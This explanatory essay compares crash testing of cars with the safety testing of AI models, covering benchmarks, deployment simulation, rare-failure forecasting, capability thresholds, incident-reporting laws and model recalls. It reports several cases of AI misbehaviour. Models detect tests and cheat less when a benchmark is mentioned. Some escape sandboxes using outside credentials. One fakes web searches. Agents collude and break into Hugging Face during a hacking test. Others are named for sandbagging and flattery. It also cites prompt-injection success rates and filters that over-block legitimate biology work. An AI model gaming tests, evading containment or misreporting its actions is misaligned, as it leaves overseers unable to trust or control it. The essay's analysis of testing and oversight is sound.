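A poor result in this kind of test is hard to interpret, because a model may fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. The second network was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems. AISI noted that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Unlike a car's crash result, a model's result can also depend on how much the tester spends on computing. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

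Mythos Preview's good result in AISI's tests also has limits, because the simulated networks have no defenders and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access. AISI is building harder tests with active defences to find out whether the model could break into well-defended networks.

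### What takes the place of the dummy?

Both AI tests copy the crash laboratory's method of creating a dangerous situation, but they lack some of the parts that connect a crash test to injuries:

| Crash testing | AILuminate | Simulated network attack |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | A request for harmful material | A network with weaknesses to exploit |
| Dummy | Nothing stands in for the victim | The simulated network stands in for a real company's |
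| Injury criterion | Percentage of replies that break the rules | Number of steps completed, out of 32 |
| Accident record | Would have to show harm that followed from chatbot replies | Would have to show attacks carried out with each model |

The main problem is linking test results to harm. A crash-test dummy's readings correspond to estimated risks of injury, but nobody can convert an AILuminate score into a number of people harmed. A chatbot that breaks the rules twice as often as another won't necessarily hurt twice as many people, because harm depends largely on who asked, what they did with the reply, and whether they could have found the same information elsewhere.

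CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about tests for biological risk. Testers can't stage an attack, so they measure a proxy, such as whether a model can supply technically sound laboratory instructions. CSET recommends also testing how a model affects what people do, for example through an "uplift study", in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it.

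Uplift studies get closer to the harm, but they are much harder to standardise than crash tests because volunteers differ in skill, creativity and mood, while crash-test dummies are almost identical. CSET cites a January 2024 RAND study in which participants planned a biological attack, and their expertise made more difference than access to a language model. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but differences between participants would complicate a new study just as much.

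### The same request in twenty wordings

Stanovsky and colleagues, who doubt that a crash-test approach can work for AI, tested how much a safety score depends on wording. They chose ten requests from each of 16 categories in AIR-Bench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests based on government regulations and company policies. A program then produced 20 versions of each of these 160 test cases by changing the formatting and surrounding instructions but not the harmful request itself.

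Each of 11 language models received all 3,200 versions, and another AI model judged whether each of the 35,200 replies was a proper refusal. If wording made no difference, a model would get about the same score for all 20 versions. The best and worst scores were at least 5% apart for most of the models, and as much as 20% apart for Mixtral 8x7B. Some models refused a request in one wording and answered it in another that meant the same thing.

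Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that benchmark results poorly predict how models behave in the real world, and that regulators who approve models based on them will certify unsafe ones. They would instead require human oversight for all high-risk uses of AI, whatever the models' scores.

The experiment shows that a score from a single wording is imprecise, but some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. If a model had a 10% chance of answering any harmful request, however it was worded, the best and worst of 20 scores would typically be about nine percentage points apart with 160 replies per wording. Real models refuse some requests almost every time, so chance probably explains less than that, and it is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

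Testers can remove much of this imprecision by averaging scores over many wordings. Even if the scores from 20 wordings were spread over 20 points, their average would be uncertain by only two or three points as an estimate for similar wordings. Crash laboratories limit similar variation by fixing the dummy's posture, but fixing the wording would be wrong for AI tests because users will word their requests however they like.

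An average is less reassuring when somebody is trying to get a harmful reply, because they can keep rewording the request. If each new wording had an independent 10% chance of working, a person who tried 20 would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. Drivers, by contrast, don't search for the crash angle at which their car fails. For a determined user, the worst wording matters more than the average, and a benchmark with fixed requests isn't designed to find it.

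The models were also small or mid-sized, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and several dated from 2024. The largest models of 2026 may be more or less sensitive to wording. More importantly, Stanovsky and colleagues compared test results only with other test results. Finding out whether a benchmark predicts real-world behaviour requires a record of what the models did after their release.

### Checking forecasts after release

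OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has such a record. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared safety tests of four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million real conversations. Its authors all worked for OpenAI, and outsiders can't check the conversations because they are private. Still, the study is the closest AI equivalent to the IIHS studies that compared crash ratings with deaths.

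One of the tests was OpenAI's usual one, which it calls Challenging Prompts. It consists of real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The other was a new method called deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model already in use, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
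4. Use an AI grader to count how many of the new replies show each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After the release, use the same grader to count misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

Most requests in the simulation are harmless, since it contains whatever people happened to ask, while the usual test contains only difficult requests. The new model is also less likely to detect that it is being tested.

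Williams and colleagues first checked whether each test could predict if a kind of harmful content would become more or less common with the next model. They made 27 comparisons, covering nine kinds of content over three releases. The simulation was right in 20 and the usual test in 16. Of the 13 cases where the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 and the usual test in seven, about as many as guessing would get right.

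Three of the usual test's six mistakes were about extremist content. The test had found no extremist replies from any model, so it couldn't detect any change between them. Crash ratings have the same weakness when nearly every car earns the top rating. The 13 cases are also less independent than they look, because a change in one model can affect several kinds of content at once.

The figures for hateful content show how a test can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another:

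| Model | Harmful replies in the usual test | Harmful replies in use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

The usual test predicted the direction of change correctly every time. But someone comparing its results for the first and last models would have expected hateful replies to halve, when in use they more than tripled.

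The test may still have been right about the models, because the rate in use depends partly on what people ask for. If more users asked for hateful material in 2026 than in 2025, the rate could rise even if each request were less likely to succeed. The best crash studies adjusted for differences between drivers, but these rates aren't adjusted for differences between users.

The usual tests were also designed to find weaknesses, not to predict how often they would appear. OpenAI still considers such tests essential for rare and severe dangers.

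### How close were the numbers?

A simulation can also predict the rate of misbehaviour itself. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7 in 100,000. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 comparisons, but some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, so even a crude forecast would get the general order right.

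Williams and colleagues therefore compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the simple forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. By their main statistical measure, the simulation did no better overall. It came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its errors were slightly larger on average. Its advantage was mainly in the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it came closer in eight of these.

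This result is relevant to Downer's argument about stable designs. In nine of the 20 categories, the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, so the old model's rate predicted the new one's fairly well. But nobody could tell from experience with the old model alone which categories would change. A simulation is most useful where the rate changes, much as a new crash test is most useful for a redesigned car.

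The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The old model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on real conversations that users had had with it. Because the users' messages now came from the right period, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because making a simulation more realistic is easier than predicting what users will ask next month.

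The service also changes after a model is released. For the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. OpenAI adjusts the standing instructions and other parts of the service while people are using it, which may explain some of this variation. Testing a model on its release day therefore can't establish how the product will behave two months later.

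OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but the paper's appendix describes two rounds of registration. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Nobody could have adjusted the new forecasts to fit the results, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The first forecasts had smaller errors than those based on the usual test, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

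### Could outsiders do the same?

IIHS can compare its ratings with deaths because American accident records are open to researchers. Conversations with chatbots are private, so an outside tester can't easily repeat OpenAI's study.

Williams and colleagues also tried replacing recent private conversations with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They had each new model write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given way, they were right 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but less accurate than a buyer would want. WildChat was collected from users of older ChatGPT models, so it may work less well for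 other companies' products.

Companies could publish more of what they measure, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that the usual data, such as clicks, speed and the number of returning users, shows only whether a product is meeting the company's goals. It doesn't show whether the product helps people check its answers, or who has to put things right when it makes a mistake. The paper calls for standard ways to measure such things in products that people are using, because the usual data can't confirm a model's benchmark results.

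The IIHS studies counted deaths, but even OpenAI's study does not measure harm. It compares what an AI grader found in a simulation with what the same grader found in real conversations. If the grader overlooks some kind of harmful reply, it will do so both times, and the forecast will still look accurate. The equivalent for cars would be to put a dummy in every car on the road and check whether its readings matched those from the laboratory. A match would show that the laboratory crashes were realistic, but not that the readings corresponded to injuries.

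The study also can't show how well tests predict very rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, which is about the number of conversations it sampled from each of the three earlier models. A failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day on a service that handled a billion messages daily. A failure that occurred once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Testers can search for such failures with deliberately difficult requests, but they would need an enormous number of real conversations to check their estimate of the rate.

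## Can tests cover a system that people use for anything?

Test coverage is the share of conditions in real use that the tests give information about. A few staged crashes have useful coverage because people use cars for driving and investigators have recorded which kinds of crash hurt people. Nobody has a similar record for a general-purpose AI model, because its users decide what to use it for.

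Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes some uses of the company's newest model before its release. People used it to design three working electronic devices, solve two open problems in black hole physics, and write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check. Someone writing safety tests a year earlier could hardly have listed these uses, let alone the ones customers found later.

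### Uses that appear after release

People find new uses partly because each model can do things that earlier ones couldn't, so records of how people used the old model are least informative about the new uses. Deployment simulation, OpenAI's method of replaying recent conversations with a new model, has this weakness. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that old conversations may not reveal risks that come with new abilities.

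Testers can avoid part of the problem by listing harms instead of uses. AILuminate does this with its 12 categories, so a request for help with a violent crime counts the same way in a chat about chemistry as in one about a novel. But lists of harms have gaps too. Nobody had a category for "calculator hacking" until it appeared in GPT-5.1, which did sums in its web browser while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated search through simulated conversations would have caught this before release, even without a category for it. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the fault was fairly common and already known to the researchers.

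A developer can also shorten the list of uses by restricting what people may do with the model. Makers of self-driving cars limit their safety cases in the same way when they specify the roads and weather the cars may drive in. If a company sold a model only for answering questions about train tickets, with a filter that blocked all other requests, testers could cover most of its uses in an afternoon.

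Anthropic restricts its newest model by subject and by customer. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, so Anthropic knows who its Mythos customers are. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's filters block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and a different Claude model answers the blocked requests. For public use, testers then have to show that the filters work, which is a narrower task than showing that the model behaves well in every possible conversation about biology.

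Such restrictions can block legitimate work, because very few biologists are trying to make a weapon. In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Both can be true if the old filters stopped many harmless requests, but outsiders can't tell whether they did from the number of blocks. The filters also cover only two subjects, so the model can still be used for law, medicine, money and everything else. A developer who blocked most of these uses to make testing easier would give up much of what customers pay for.

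### A hundred and twenty failures a week

Suppose testers could draw 30 million requests at random from everything people will ask after the release, and the model failed on none of them. By the rule of three, which also gave the test distances for self-driving cars, the testers could be 95% confident that the model fails less than once in 10 million requests. If 1.2 billion people each send one request a week, that rate still allows about 120 failures a week.

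These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how the size of the test limits what testers can promise:

| Random requests tested without a failure | Failure rate that testers can rule out | Failures a week that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 3,600 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 120 |
| 3.6 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 |

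According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while models in use handle billions every day. AILuminate's official test has 12,000 requests, but its writers chose them to provoke harmful replies, so they aren't a random sample.

Testers could in principle run a much larger test. A hundred cars would need centuries to drive the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but computers can work on millions of requests at once. Even the last row of the table equals only three weeks of use. Judging the replies is harder, because no team of people can read 30 million of them and another AI model has to do it. If that model wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, people will have 30,000 false alarms to check. If it overlooks half of the real failures, the testers can rule out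 only failure rates above one in 5 million, which could still mean up to 240 failures a week.

The weakest assumption is that the tested requests are representative. Suppose that 1% of requests after release are of a kind missing from the sample, and that the model fails on one in 10,000 of these. These requests alone would produce 1,200 failures a week, ten times the supposed maximum. Testing another 30 million requests of the kinds already sampled would not reveal how often the model fails on the missing kind.

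A product can also change how people use it or behave around it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. That record may no longer apply if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. Similarly, someone who has had a year of good answers from a chatbot may start asking it about decisions they used to take to a doctor.

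Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to learn more about rare failures from a small test. A model's replies are partly random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and answer it the thousandth time. Instead of recording only whether the model refused, they estimate each request's probability of getting a harmful reply. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful reply to n requests is

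1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of this risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise in a fairly regular pattern as the number of requests grows, so the researchers can extend the pattern to more requests than they tested.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests gets a harmful reply once in a million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000 tries. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it keeps falling by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the riskiest of 100,000 requests will get a harmful reply about once in 60 tries. A test of 1,000 requests can therefore be used to predict a failure that did not occur during the test.

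When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a remote risk from a likely one. The method addresses the problem of scale, but it assumes that later requests come from the same mix as the test requests and that people don't change their requests in response to the model's replies.

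### People who look for weaknesses

Some people adapt their requests to get round safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI and others tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day. The testers had to find every weakness, because users needed only one. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is likely to be inadequate against such users, who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous requests.

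Attackers can also spread a request over a long conversation. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-request tests may not show how a model behaves in real situations. A model may refuse at first and then comply as the user gradually changes the context.

Tests can still show which models are easier to attack. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured how often attackers could take control of a model by hiding instructions in material that it reads, such as a web page. Across 15 kinds of attack, the success rate ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for a model from Nvidia, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Buyers can use a difference that large much as they use crash ratings, but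 it doesn't show how either model would fare against kinds of attack that Gray Swan didn't test.

Developers have a better chance against attackers if they test the complete product. A crash laboratory tests a whole car, because a seat that does well on its own may come loose from the floor. A chatbot likewise consists of a model, its standing instructions, its filters and any tools it can use, such as a web browser. A filter may still stop an attacker who gets past the model's training, and the company can close the account of anyone who keeps trying. A Fable user would learn little from a test of Mythos without filters about the replies they will get to questions on biology, since another model writes many of those replies.

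This approach works best when one company controls the whole product. But developers also sell access to their models to other businesses, which add instructions and connect the model to their own databases and software, so there is no single complete product to test. The developer can test typical combinations, and each business can test its own, though a small firm may lack the skill or money to do it well.

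### Models that can tell they are being tested

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests, but AI models can pick up a similar ability without anybody intending it. A model has this ability if its output depends on signs that distinguish tests from real use, even if nothing like human suspicion is involved.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three leading American developers did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no ability to do this to nearly the American level within a few months.

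Developers report the same trend. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test, and that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In one set of tests, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic doesn't say how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

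A model may behave well because the situation looks like a test. Li and colleagues point out that it may also behave badly because the situation looks like a simulation in which nothing has consequences. Test results could then make the model look more dangerous than it is.

The evidence conflicts on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. However, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the LessWrong user peralice (2026), reports a small experiment in which mentioning a benchmark reduced cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1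 the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The two findings are compatible if the effect was small in earlier models and has grown in the newest one.

Good results are harder to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, where the model could complete most of the tasks only by getting out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 may be much better behaved, but the figure would also fall if it held back only when a situation looked like a test. Opus 5.5 less often showed signs of recognising a test than Mythos 5.2 did, yet its rate was almost the same at 3.3%, which is some evidence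 that the improvement is real.

In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions, because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

OpenAI turns real conversations into simulated ones for testing. When it asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, the model picked out nearly all of the traditional ones, but labelled only 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. This suggests that the model couldn't tell a simulation from real use. The method works well for ordinary requests, but it is much less useful for checking what a model would do in a rare and dangerous situation, because ordinary conversations contain hardly any such situations.

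### Harm that spreads, and harm during the test

A model's failure, unlike a car crash, can harm people who are nowhere near it and have never used the model. If a model helps somebody break into a company's network, the victims are the company and its customers. Failures can also happen in large numbers at once, because every copy of a model is the same. This is convenient for testers, but a trick that works on one copy will work on all of them until the developer changes something, and the first person to find the trick can publish it.

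Most products can be tested safely, but Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, questioned whether this is true of advanced AI. A company usually builds a product, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. He noted that a faulty brake line is little danger to the public until the car is on public roads, so it makes sense to check the car just before release.

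Korzekwa gave two reasons why that doesn't work for advanced AI. One is that nobody can yet reliably predict from tests how a finished system will behave in use. In one of his examples, a researcher named Charles Ofria was running a computer simulation of evolution and wanted to remove organisms that copied themselves too fast, so he measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment but kept doing so everywhere else.

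The other reason is that a capable system may cause harm during development and testing. It might escape its test environment by exploiting a flaw in the software or by persuading someone to help. A check before release would come too late to prevent that.

When Korzekwa wrote this, his evidence was mostly small research systems and general arguments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their ability to hack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

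The attack was far less serious than the catastrophe Korzekwa worried about, but it happened during a test and harmed another company. A crash laboratory can contain its tests with a thick wall, and new car models don't get better at breaking through it. In September, Anthropic described the risk of misaligned behaviour from its newest models as low, after describing the risk from an earlier model as very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

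Testers can reduce the danger by giving a model imitation tools. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms that testers are trying to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had a second AI model write the replies that websites, files and other services would have sent. When the second model had enough background material, a third model did no better than guessing at telling the imitations from real sessions. An imitation service can't leak real secrets, but the computers that run the test still have to be secure.

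Korzekwa didn't offer an alternative to the product-safety approach, and he accepted that similar rules might be useful alongside others. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes a related argument from aviation, that aircraft are safe to use because engineers reduced the danger through their decisions throughout development, and that finding no problems at the end isn't enough. For AI, this would mean assessing the danger before and during training, when a developer can still change how it builds the model.

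### Testing what a model cannot do

There is one kind of test that avoids most of these difficulties. Instead of asking how a model behaves, testers ask whether it is able to do a dangerous task at all. The argument has three steps:

1. Choose a task that somebody would need the model's help with in order to cause serious harm.
2. Remove the model's safeguards and do everything possible to make it succeed, with expert instructions, useful tools and many attempts.
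3. If it still fails, conclude that it will also fail for everyone else.

If a model can't do a harmful task under the best available prompting, it can't do that task in any use. Testers don't need to list every use or try billions of requests, because no use will give the model an ability it lacks. An attacker's clever wording won't succeed either, if the testers' wording was at least as good. Similarly, a severe crash test covers milder crashes of the same kind.

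AI companies relied on this argument for several years. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from around the start of 2025, calls it "safety-through-incompetence". Lawrence Chan of METR explained there that companies implicitly used low scores to justify their releases. If a model can't pass a biology quiz, it probably can't help anybody make a biological weapon. A high score removes that reassurance, but it doesn't prove that the model can help, because making a weapon takes much more than passing a quiz.

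The argument fails if the testers didn't get the best out of the model. Crash testers know how fast the car was going, but AI testers can't be sure that nobody will find instructions next month that make the model perform better. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes an exercise in which experts worked on research problems with the model's help. Some teams ran into serious practical problems, which according to the card may have come from the software and tools around the model rather than the model itself, so a better interface might have raised the results. Li and colleagues mention another possibility, that a model deliberately performs badly on a test.

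New tools can also invalidate a test result. Suppose a model fails a task because it can't run a specialised program, and a customer later connects it to one. The model itself hasn't changed, but the test no longer applies. Giving a model more computation can have a similar effect, as Claude Mythos Preview's simulated attacks suggested.

Above all, the argument from inability fails once the model can do the task. LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, came out in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model scored 75% on the part about correcting laboratory instructions, close to human experts' score of about 79%. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, predicted in the Transformer article that such arguments would fail within a year.

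By late 2026 the tests had partly failed. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached the second, and in November it concluded the same about Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November decision but asks what result would have changed it. Experts who graded one exercise estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If Anthropic hasn't said in advance how many days would be too many, a series of modest improvements could pass the second threshold without any one model appearing to cross it.

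Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and little margin is left. Anthropic said that its use of Mythos 5.2 did not double its rate of progress. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, though that estimate was for a more recent internal model. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged the day after the release that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5.2 may well be correct, but an estimate of 1.9 against a limit of 2 gives little reassurance when the company replaces its models every few months.

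Developers can sometimes argue by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, states that the model is not more capable overall than the previously assessed Fable 5. This resembles a carry-over rating for a car that hasn't changed much. It saves work on a company's weaker models but can't help with its strongest one.

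The comparison with crash severity is also limited because a model can do some kinds of harm without any rare ability, just as early airbags could kill people in slow crashes. A model that is very bad at hacking can still encourage a desperate person to hurt themselves. Tests of ability can rule out catastrophes that depend on expert skill, but testers still have to measure behaviour to assess everyday harms.

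They also have to do this once a model passes the limit. As Chan put it, the claim then changes from the AI being unable to do dangerous things to it being unable to do them while people watch it closely. Testers can check this by having people, often with AI help, look for ways the model could defeat the precautions. Shlegeris compares this to how banks prepare for a dishonest cashier. The method is useful because it doesn't assume the model is well behaved, but the testers again have to think of the tricks that might work.

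A mathematical proof could in principle cover every request at once. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to prove that a system meets a written definition of safety, using a mathematical model of how its actions affect the world. Engineers do write such proofs for some small, critical programs. For a general-purpose AI model, developers would have to define what counts as harm and what counts as causing it, and their mathematical model would have to include everything the system might affect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that these ideas are hard to formalise in general. For a chatbot, the range of things it might affect is also as open-ended as its uses.

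## Does AI have the accident records and recalls that back up crash tests?

Some failures will get past any test, so developers and regulators also have to find them after release and correct the product. Governments began building institutions to do this for cars more than fifty years ago. The equivalents for AI are new, and several American ones won't start work until 2027 or later.

### Who records the failures?

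American studies of crash ratings rely heavily on the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, which NHTSA has run since 1975. It is meant to include every crash on a public road that kills somebody within 30 days. Analysts in each state compile it from police reports, death certificates and other official records. They note each vehicle's make, model and year, where people sat and whether they wore belts. Carmakers play no part in this, so they can't keep a crash out of the record by deciding that their car wasn't to blame.

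AI laws rely mainly on developers to report their own failures. The European Union's AI Act requires reports from makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

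| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

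*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the shorter deadline a marked departure from California's law. All three states also give a developer 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The laws differ more in what they count. In the EU, a serious incident includes a single death to which an AI system contributed, even indirectly, as well as serious harm to health, property or the environment. California recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

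1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
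4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four. New York's law words the fourth almost identically, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

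Everyday harms mostly fall outside this definition. If a chatbot encouraged one person to commit suicide, probably none of the four would apply, whereas a crash that kills one person always belongs in NHTSA's record. Even the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might not count. It caused no known injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls and had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe by doing so, which is open to legal dispute.

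The definition also leaves out most near misses, although aviation became safe partly by studying them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company in California that discovers a substantial danger to the public needn't tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must, however, send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which may reveal some of these dangers. LawAI adds that the law doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation if they report a danger.

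Researchers won't be able to use the incident reports as they use crash records. According to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request, and companies' trade secrets may be removed even from the copies that legislators see. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report from 2027. Illinois will do the same from 2029, with anonymous, combined figures. Kahane could compare crash-test scores with deaths because he knew which two cars had collided and who was driving each one. If a yearly report gave a total of seven incidents without naming the models, researchers couldn't tell which model was safer or whether its test results had been right.

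The public can also report incidents, and volunteers collect news stories about AI failures in public databases. These sources can reveal a new kind of harm, as owners' complaints do for cars. But a car crash is usually obvious, while someone who loses money after following a chatbot's advice may never connect the loss to the advice. Even if they do, they may not know which version of the model they used.

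### How many failures, out of how many uses?

Suppose one developer reports six incidents in a year across 60 billion requests to its models, and another reports two across 5 billion. The second had fewer incidents but a rate four times as high, with one incident per 2.5 billion requests compared with one per 10 billion.

Governments publish the number of registered vehicles and an estimate of the miles driven. The Illinois law requires AI developers to publish a new model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not how much people use it. An incident report under the law needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. Developers have the missing figures. OpenAI's study of its GPT-5 models gave rates of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, so the company can evidently count both failures and uses, at least in a sample.

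Even with published totals, researchers would need to agree on what to count. Miles differ in risk, since motorways are safer than country roads, but requests differ more, from a question about spelling to an instruction to spend all night rewriting a company's software. A useful record would count requests separately for different kinds of task and show how often the model could act without somebody checking its work. No American state requires such a record, though a developer could probably supply rough figures at little cost.

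### Taking back a model

AI developers can correct a fault more easily than carmakers if they run the model on their own computers. Users then only send requests over the internet, so the developer can replace the model for everyone.

OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April it gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, its main model at the time. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could also reinforce users' doubts and anger or encourage them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

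The faulty ChatGPT update was released and corrected in less than a week, and users didn't have to do anything. By contrast, about a third of the cars recalled in the United States never get repaired. But the faulty update reached users as quickly as the correction did, whereas a carmaker usually takes months to put a bad part into a large number of cars.

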